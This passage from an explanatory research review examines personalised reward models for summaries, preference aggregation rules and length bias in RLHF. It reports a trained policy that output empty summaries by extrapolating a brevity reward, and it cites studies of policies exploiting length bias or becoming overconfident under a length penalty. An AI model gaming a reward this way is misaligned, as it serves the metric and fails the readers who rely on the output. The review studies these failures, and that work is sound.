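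With LLaMA 3 8B as the language model, the personal and clustered versions that adapted the representation both beat the pooled model (p < 0.006). The versions that froze the representation did worse. A frozen language model may not contain the features on which these annotators differ, and if so, reweighting the features it has cannot recover them.

This is the most favourable result for personalisation on real summary choices, but its size is hard to judge because the team shows the accuracies only in a chart. The significance test compares three training runs of each method, so it suggests that the advantage would hold in another run but doesn't show whether it would hold for five other annotators. Unlike Li's experiment, this one had no unseen annotators to check that.

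### Learning a starting point

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is built for people who have made few comparisons. It scores a summary with a few shared base functions $\phi_k$ and gives each person a weight on each one:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each annotator's weights start from the same values, and the model adjusts them with a step of gradient descent on that annotator's comparisons. Suppose one base function measures detail and the other accuracy, and both weights start at 0.5. The longer beach summary scores 1 point higher for detail and 0.2 higher for accuracy, so its weighted total is 0.6 higher and the model gives it a 65% chance of being chosen. A new annotator picks the shorter one. A step of size 1 lowers the weight on detail to −0.15 and the weight on accuracy to 0.37, which reduces the longer summary's chance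 to 48%.

Training adjusts the starting weights and base functions so that this step works well. For each person, the algorithm takes the step using 10% of their comparisons, measures the loss on the other 90%, and then changes the starting weights and base functions to reduce that loss. It also gives more influence to people whose loss is high after the step. Someone whose loss is 0.3 above the threshold counts nearly twice as much, per unit of loss, as someone whose loss is 0.3 below it.

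The team tested the method on the real choices of its 40 summary annotators. With 100 training comparisons per seen annotator, the method was right 68.7% of the time for seen annotators and 69.0% for unseen ones, who each supplied 50 comparisons. The pooled model was right 67.8% of the time for both groups. With 150 training comparisons, the method led by 0.9 points for seen annotators and 1.3 for unseen ones.

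These figures are for the version built on the first Skywork reward model, a public model trained on general preference data. A version built on its successor scored higher, at 69.6%, but the successor was already 1.8 points more accurate on summaries before any training on these annotators' choices. The pooled baseline apparently used the first model, so the fair comparison is with the version built on that model, which shows the smaller gain. Pooled training raised the first Skywork model's accuracy from 62.6% to 67.8%, about five times as much as personalisation then added.

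The lead is consistent across 20 random divisions of the annotators, so the choice of division is unlikely to explain it. But personal taste may contribute little to the lead. With only one base function, a person's weight scales all the scores but can't change their order unless it becomes negative. Cai's team found that adding a second base function helped only slightly, and adding more brought no noticeable further improvement. The personal step is also very short. At the published learning rate of 0.005, the optimiser's first step moves each weight by only about 0.005, although the effect depends on the scale of the base functions.

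### The people whom the models serve worst

Average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority, so Cai and colleagues also looked at the 10, 20 and 50% of people with the lowest accuracy. A chart shows that their method was more accurate than its rivals for all three groups, both on the summaries and on PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot answers. On PRISM, its accuracy for the lowest 10% of seen participants was 37.9%, well below chance. Without the extra weight on difficult people, it was 37.5%.

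A figure below 50% is weak evidence that some people have opposite tastes, because most PRISM participants had only a few conversations, and half of those went into training. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance alone. To find out who is badly served, one would have to pick the people with the lowest accuracy on some of their choices and then measure accuracy on their other choices.

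The summary data are better suited to this because each annotator had almost 1,900 test comparisons, so chance changes the model's accuracy for each person by only about a percentage point. But the worst tenth of 40 annotators is four people, and the model could predict their choices poorly because they prefer short summaries, have some other unusual taste or were careless.

### Other methods on the same choices

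Cai's team ran several earlier methods on the same data. One of them, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), also mixes shared reward functions with personal weights. As in PAL, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and a new annotator's comparisons change only the weights. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of their model. Their training loss is averaged over each person's comparisons before being summed across people, so annotators who made more comparisons don't get extra influence.

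*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder network that reads a set of comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$. The reward $r(x,y,z)$ depends on that vector. The model is trained to predict accurately while keeping the distribution close to a shared starting distribution. It needs no table of annotators, because the encoder can read a newcomer's comparisons directly. A wide distribution indicates uncertainty about what the person wants, which helps in choosing informative questions.

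Poddar and colleagues motivate their approach with the example of a population in which some people want detailed answers and others want concise ones. They report that it improves on existing methods by 10 to 25% on two language tasks with conflicting preferences. On annotators' real choices between summaries, the same approach did no better than a pooled model.

The table compares the published gains on summaries, measured in percentage points over a pooled model from the same test. The figures from Cai's team are based on 100 training comparisons per seen annotator.

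| Method | Tested by | Labels | People | Gain, seen | Gain, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | Li and colleagues | Simulated | 10 seen | +32.1 | −0.1 |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | Chen and colleagues | Simulated | 10 seen | +32.8 | – |
| Reward model, individual embeddings | Li and colleagues | Real | 10 seen | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | Li and colleagues | Real | 10 seen | +0.9 | +1.0 |
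| Personal weights or two clusters | Park and colleagues | Real | 5 seen | Positive, charted only | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Cai and colleagues | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| LoRe | Cai and colleagues | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Variational preference learning | Cai and colleagues | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| PAL | Cai and colleagues | Real | 20 seen, 20 unseen | −2.0 | −1.9 |

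PAL has the largest gain on simulated labels and the worst result on real ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different teams using different language models, and the test on real labels had much less training data. Still, they show that success with simulated length preferences poorly predicts success with real annotators.

On PRISM, with 1,287 participants, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.5 points for seen participants and 0.7 for unseen ones. Variational preference learning did about as well as the pooled model, while LoRe did more than a point worse and PAL nearly three points worse. Fitting each person's weights separately, without a learned starting point, also did worse than not personalising. These results agree with the earlier findings that personal information adds almost nothing to predictions of PRISM participants' choices.

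### Preferences written out in advance

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on pairs of answers designed to differ in what one particular person wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that the asker cares about. A language model wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them, and a reward model has to prefer the first. Without the list or the person's history, the best model chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. A language model given the list chose correctly 98 to 99% of the time.

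No user chose between these answers, and none of them are summaries. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so a model can rank many pairs correctly without any information about the person.

The benchmark also compares personalised reward models with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the result depends on the underlying language model. With an 8-billion-parameter model and no user profile, variational preference learning beat the ordinary model by almost 10 points on lifestyle questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the ordinary reward model beat every personalised one in all three subject areas. Each person in the benchmark has only one question, so the researchers had to adapt methods designed to learn from a person's repeated choices. The results therefore provide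 little evidence about whether those methods can learn which summaries an annotator prefers.

Another experiment is a reason to be cautious about small differences in accuracy. The researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and also to train a policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best answers with both methods. Cai's team measured only how well its models predict choices, not whether people would like the resulting summaries better.

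### Why might the real gains be so small?

Noise can explain some of the errors made by Li's pooled model, but not all of them. If the 72% agreement rate applies to the test pairs, the highest accuracy a pooled model could reach is between 72%, if some pairs are clear and annotators choose at random on the rest, and 83%, if every pair is equally hard. Li's pooled model scored 60%, at least 12 points below that ceiling. A personalised model could exceed the ceiling only if some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

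Random choices shrink any gain in proportion to their share of the data. If 56% of choices were random, a gain of 32 points would still be 14 points. To shrink it to 1.5 points, about 95% of choices would have to be random, and then no model could be right much more than 52% of the time.

Accounting for differences in annotators' reliability could also improve a model without capturing anyone's individual taste. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an older model in which an annotator follows the shared scores with probability $\beta$ and the reversed scores otherwise. As long as $\beta$ is above one half for every annotator, they are all more likely to choose the same option in each pair. Knowing $\beta$ can therefore improve the shared scores, by giving careless annotators less influence, but it can't tailor the ranking to one person. This improvement would help seen and unseen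 annotators equally, which is the pattern in Li's results.

Too little data could plausibly explain the results on PRISM, but not those for the prolific summary annotators. Even the least prolific of Li's ten annotators made 1,209 training comparisons. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to estimate a person's weight on length with a standard error of about 0.2, well below the illustrative spread of 0.9 between people. In Cai's test, increasing the data from 100 to 150 comparisons per annotator also left the lead for seen annotators unchanged.

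The annotators may have had similar tastes, because Stiennon's team trained them and kept those who agreed with the researchers. PRISM participants had no such training, so if selection were the only obstacle, personalised models should do much better on PRISM. They don't, but PRISM has too few choices per person for that result to be conclusive. A conclusive test would need many comparisons from each of many people who weren't trained or selected to agree with researchers.

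Even real differences in taste may barely affect accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a model reverses its ranking of a pair. In the earlier illustration, annotators' weights on length average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.9. If two summaries are equally good but one is 35% longer, only about 8% of these annotators lean towards the shorter one, and they choose it only about 53% of the time. A model given everyone's exact weight would therefore be only about half a percentage point more accurate on such pairs than always choosing the longer summary. Gains of around one point on real choices are thus compatible with length preferences that vary as much, relative to their average, as those in PRISM.

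The predicted probabilities would be more informative than accuracy. An annotator with a weight of 0.35 picks the longer summary 53% of the time, and one with a weight of 2.15 picks it 66% of the time. Both favour the longer summary, so the difference between them shows up in the loss but not in accuracy.

The annotators could also differ in something other than length, such as how they weigh accuracy against coverage. An embedding can represent that too, so it should still produce a gain, although a subtle preference may be harder to learn than a rule about length. One could test whether length is involved by fitting a separate length weight for each annotator on half of their comparisons and checking it on the other half. If the weights don't hold on the second half but the personalised model still predicts better, the annotators differ in something other than length.

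*TIGER* (2026) demonstrates a more general test, on ratings of research ideas. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, three language models also acted as raters, and each rater had a separate reward model. For every rater, the reward model trained on their own scores predicted their preferences more accurately than the other four did. Two people are a small sample, and tastes in research may differ more than tastes in summaries. But the same test would work with Li's annotators and needs no new data. It would involve scoring each annotator's held-out comparisons with their own embedding, the other nine annotators' embeddings and the generic one. If an annotator's own embedding does no better than another annotator's, the model has not learned that person's taste.

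## What should a summariser do once it knows that people differ?

A model can predict exactly which summaries each person prefers and still write useless ones. Li and colleagues trained a policy on simulated length preferences and tested it on 50 posts from the evaluation data. For the three annotators in the minority group, it output only the end-of-text marker. For the seven in the majority group, it wrote much longer summaries. Li's team counts the empty summaries as a success. The training data contained none, so the policy must have extrapolated the rule that shorter is always better.

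### Why the best summary was empty

Someone who picks the shorter summary every time does so with probability 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, this requires

$$\sigma\big(r(\text{shorter})-r(\text{longer})\big)=1$$

and no finite gap between the two rewards is large enough. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can't hold such a policy back, because the best policy multiplies the odds of the shorter summary by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is infinite for any $\beta$. The empty text is shorter than every other text, so it wins. "Always longer" has no best summary at all, since any summary could be longer still. The policy did stop writing for the majority, perhaps because endless text means avoiding the end marker at every step, while an empty summary takes only one step.

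The reward can favour an empty summary even when a person's choices are not perfectly consistent. Suppose someone picks the shorter of two summaries 70% of the time when they differ by 10 tokens. A reward that falls by 0.085 per token fits these choices and keeps the gaps in reward finite, but the empty summary still gets the highest reward, 2.4 points more than one of 28 tokens. At the $\beta$ of 0.5 in Li's test, that difference multiplies the odds of writing nothing rather than the 28-token summary by about 115. At the 0.05 that Stiennon's team used, the factor is more than $10^{20}$.

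A reward with an ideal length, as in PAL, avoids this. If a reader's ideal is 24 tokens and the reward is minus the distance from it, an empty summary gets the same reward as one of 48 tokens. But the ideal is hard to find. If every summary in the data has between 24 and 48 tokens, a reader whose ideal is 24 makes the same choices as one whose ideal is zero. A few pairs that include a very short summary would distinguish these two readers.

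Another possibility is to weigh length against coverage. Suppose a summary of $\ell$ tokens captures a share $1-e^{-\ell/20}$ of what matters in a post, all of it together is worth 4 points, and each token costs the reader $c$ points of effort:

$$r(\ell)=4\,(1-e^{-\ell/20})-c\,\ell$$

The best length is then $20\ln(0.2/c)$. A reader with $c = 0.05$ per token does best with about 28 tokens, and one with $c = 0.02$ does best with about 46. Only a reader with $c$ of 0.2 or more would rather read nothing. The best length also depends on the post. If a post has twice as much worth telling, and the first words are equally informative, the best length for the reader with $c = 0.05$ doubles to about 55 tokens. A model can't learn such a reward from simulated length preferences, because the rule that produces them ignores what the summaries contain.

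### A summary for each person or each group

The best argument for personal summaries is that nobody has to compromise, because one reader can get a short summary while another gets a long one. Nobody has a reason to exaggerate their preferences either, since each person's choices affect only their own summaries. Personalisation also needs only modest extra resources if everyone shares one network and each person has a small embedding.

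However, personalised reward models have predicted real choices between summaries only about a percentage point more accurately than pooled ones, so a policy that follows them closely could often be following noise. People who discuss a post may also want to have read the same facts about it.

Park and colleagues think training a policy for each person may be impractical, and propose training one for each group instead. Their algorithm puts each person in the group whose reward model best explains that person's choices.

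Grouping users also has a practical advantage for summaries. A developer can read samples from a "short" and a "long" policy before releasing them, and would quickly notice if one produced empty summaries, but checking thousands of personal versions is much harder.

### One summary for everyone

Sometimes all readers must get the same summary, for instance at the top of a web page. Suppose 70% of the readers prefer 48 tokens and 30% prefer 24, and each reader loses 1 point for every 10 tokens the summary is above or below their preferred length. The editor can choose between three lengths.

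| Length | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | −2.4 | 0 | −1.68 | −2.4 |
| 36 tokens | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.20 | −1.2 |
| 48 tokens | 0 | −2.4 | **−0.72** | −2.4 |

Average satisfaction is highest at 48 tokens, the length the majority prefers. The worst-off group does best at 36 tokens, where both groups lose equally. Choosing 48 tokens creates the most satisfaction in total, and a reader who didn't know which group they would belong to might choose it. But the same minority would then lose on every post, which is the argument for choosing 36 instead.

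Whether the rules disagree depends on how quickly dissatisfaction grows as a summary moves away from a reader's preferred length. If dissatisfaction is the square of that distance, as in PAL's version of the ideal point, the average falls to −1.73 at 48 tokens but only to −1.44 at 36, so both rules choose 36.

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules with the average and the worst-off rule as special cases. For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of $N$ people, the combined reward is

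$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the average, and when $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. In the example, the choice switches from 48 to 36 tokens when $\alpha$ falls below about −0.7. The team justifies the family with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One axiom is that people's identities should not matter. Another is that moving reward from someone better off to someone worse off should not make the outcome rank lower, which holds only if $\alpha$ is zero or negative. The axioms do not determine $\alpha$, so they do not settle whether the summary should have 36 or 48 tokens.

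### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the worst-off rule into a training method. They prove that a policy trained on a single pooled reward gives a group less than it could have had, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. Their method sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

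This differs slightly from the rule in Park's family. Chakraborty's team averages each group's reward over everything the policy writes and then takes the lowest average, while Park's version takes the lowest reward for each summary separately. A policy that chooses between 24 and 48 tokens at random, with equal probability, gives both groups −1.2 on average, so MaxMin-RLHF rates it as highly as one that always writes 36. Under Park's version, the random policy scores −2.4 because every summary serves one of the groups badly.

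Both versions also need a way to compare one group's scores with another's, and the zeros in the table are only a convention. Subtracting 3 from all the minority's scores changes no predictions, but it makes the minority worst off at every length, so the worst-off rule picks 24 tokens. That shift doesn't change which length the average picks, but a change of scale can. If the minority's scores were three times as large, the average would also pick 24 tokens. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale reflects how consistently people choose, so the average gives extra weight to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more. A developer could set the groups' weights by hand, an approach that *MPO* (2025) reviews alongside MaxMin-RLHF, but someone would still have to justify them.

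Chakraborty's team first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. The more positive review won 80% of the simulated comparisons, and the shorter one won the other 20%. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. This conflict is easy to resolve because one group cares only about sentiment and the other only about length, but no single summary can please both the 24-token and the 48-token readers.

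In a larger test, closer to a dispute over length, GPT-4 played users who wanted either concise or very informative chatbot answers, and also judged the results. With ten concise users for every informative one, the pooled policy beat the untrained model 54% of the time for the concise group and 46% for the informative group. MaxMin reached 54.5% and 56%. But its reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of both kinds of user, and a pooled policy trained on equal numbers reached 53.7% and 54%. Most of the minority's gain may therefore come from balanced data rather than the worst-off rule, although with only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance.

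### When people can exaggerate

Readers who share a summary have a reason to misstate what they want. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which people assign a probability to each option instead of picking one. Suppose one reader gives the shorter of two summaries 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The worst-off rule takes the lowest probability anyone gave each summary, 20% for the shorter and 40% for the longer, and rescales these to one third and two thirds.

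If the one reader instead claims 87% for the shorter summary, the lowest figures become 0.2 and 0.13, and the result is about 60% for the shorter summary, which is what that reader wanted. The lie works however many other readers there are. If the rule simply averaged the reports of 100 people, the same lie would move the result only from 20.4% to 20.7%. So the rule that protects minorities best is also very easy for one person to manipulate.

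Their remedy is to charge people for the harm that their reports do to others. If $P_j$ is person $j$'s report, $\bar P$ is the combined result and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, person $i$ pays

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,\bar P)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p)$$

Each person's charge is how much farther the others end up from the result than they would if it had been chosen for them alone. A person whose report doesn't change the result is charged nothing. Park's team proves that everyone then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, as long as the combined result minimises the total distance. The proof assumes that people weigh the charge against their distance from the result in the same units.

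The team suggests that a government could levy such charges as a tax, or that a company could build them into annotators' pay. That seems disproportionate for a dispute over a dozen tokens, and paid annotators who never use the summariser have little reason to exaggerate their preferences. Exaggeration is a more serious problem when a product learns from its own users' choices.

### Is length a bias or a taste?

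All these rules take people's length preferences at face value. Many researchers instead see a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher as a flaw that policies exploit. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on three sets of comparisons between answers, then measured how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The share was 53% on technical questions, 27% on a set of dialogues, and only 2% on WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to open-ended questions.

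Singhal's team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The judges may have liked length, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the formula's answers averaged 118 tokens and the learned reward's averaged 230. The team accepts that length can be a legitimate goal when it brings more information, but objects that the reward models had learned little else.

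If length is a flaw, the obvious remedy is to remove it from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs that together have to predict people's choices. A term in the loss makes one output follow length as closely as possible and the other as little as possible. The policy then trains only on the second output. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects a finished reward model while it is in use, both for length and for features such as bold type and exclamation marks.

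Removing the link between score and length often works only partly. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation between the two from 0.53 to 0.47, the best result among the methods the paper compared. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model on unfamiliar data.

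Policies can also replace one flaw with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty on every token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on removing biases reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. A policy that writes for readers who like brevity could also express too much confidence. In the post about the car crash, for example, it could save words by stating that the other car was speeding, when the driver only believed so.

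### What removal erases, and what representation preserves

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured how much accuracy was lost on the WebGPT comparisons by removing length as a factor. They counted errors separately for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

| Reward model | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
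|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59% |
| *ODIN* | 45% | 39% | 58% |
| Length weighted by question | 30% | 47% | 63% |

The last row shows their own method, which estimates from the question how much length should count. This estimate is the same for everyone who asks the same question, so the method represents differences between questions but not between readers.

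Removing length from the score cuts errors on the kind of choice made by people who like brevity from 64% to less than 40%, but the score then no longer depends on length for anyone. If a 28-token and a 40-token summary are otherwise equally good, they get the same score for every reader, and the policy's summaries will be about as long as the starting model's. Adding personal weights to such a score can't recover a preference for short summaries, because the score no longer includes the feature on which people differ.

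Removing only the average length preference would keep the differences between people but misstate what each person wants. In PRISM, only a small minority seems to prefer shorter answers. Subtracting the average weight on length from everyone's weight would make about half of the participants appear to prefer shorter answers.

Representing every recorded preference carries the opposite risk of treating a bias as a real preference. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. An annotator who skims two summaries and picks the one that looks more thorough may do so consistently, even when judging the same pair twice. A personalised reward model would learn this habit and reward padding, which the same person might dislike when reading the summary in full. Some of a reward model's bias towards length may not come from people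 at all. The standard reward model in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* learned to favour length even though, according to that paper, its training data contained no explicit preference for it.

As Lamparth and colleagues point out, preference data alone can't fully determine which features people value and which merely accompany something they value. Pairs that separate length from content would help. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) constructs pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content, to train a reward model that disregards verbosity. Annotators could judge the same kinds of pairs. Someone who wants detail has no reason to choose a padded version of the same summary, while someone who picks whatever looks longer will choose it. A developer could then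 correct for the habit of picking longer summaries while preserving the preference for detail.

### Letting the reader choose

The simplest alternative is to let readers say how long a summary they want. This requires no record of their past choices and no theory of why they made them. It also lets the same person choose a single sentence on the train and a full paragraph before a meeting. Length is unusually easy to check because software can count the words. If a summary is too long, the software can request another version, so the model doesn't have to follow the instruction perfectly the first time.

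A stated length also removes much of the conflict between the two views of length. If the reader asks for 30 words, the reward model only has to rank 30-word summaries, so a score without a length preference is the right one for training the policy. Wu's team did something similar when it asked annotators to judge book summaries in light of how long the summaries were.

Inferring preferences can still help where instructions fall short. In Li and colleagues' test with six simulated users, P-DPO beat the starting model in 70% of comparisons on average, even when that model had been told the user's preference in words. But P-DPO had an advantage, because it had learned from the judge's own interpretation of each instruction.

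Li's team also tested P-DPO on PRISM, where real participants had described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Both P-DPO and an ordinary DPO model received these descriptions, but only P-DPO had embeddings trained on the participants' choices. GPT-4o, playing each participant, rated P-DPO's answer at least as good as the DPO model's in 62 to 66% of 76 cases. This overstates P-DPO's advantage, because ties counted as wins for both models, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. P-DPO had no personal embeddings for half of the 20 participants, because it had not seen them in training.

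Both tests used small models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models follow written instructions better, so inferred preferences probably add less now, at least for a preference as easy to state as length.

Inferring preferences from a reader's past choices is more useful when the reader can't easily state them. A reader may know that a summary is too long without knowing how many words would be right, or may want every detail of a legal dispute but only one sentence about a stranger's date. Bu and colleagues found that the link between length and human ratings varied between online communities for subjects such as baking, academia and legal advice, so a fixed word count is a crude instruction. Many readers will never state a length, so the summariser needs a default for them. It could infer one from their past choices, keep it within a range that the developer has checked, and let any length they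 do state take precedence.
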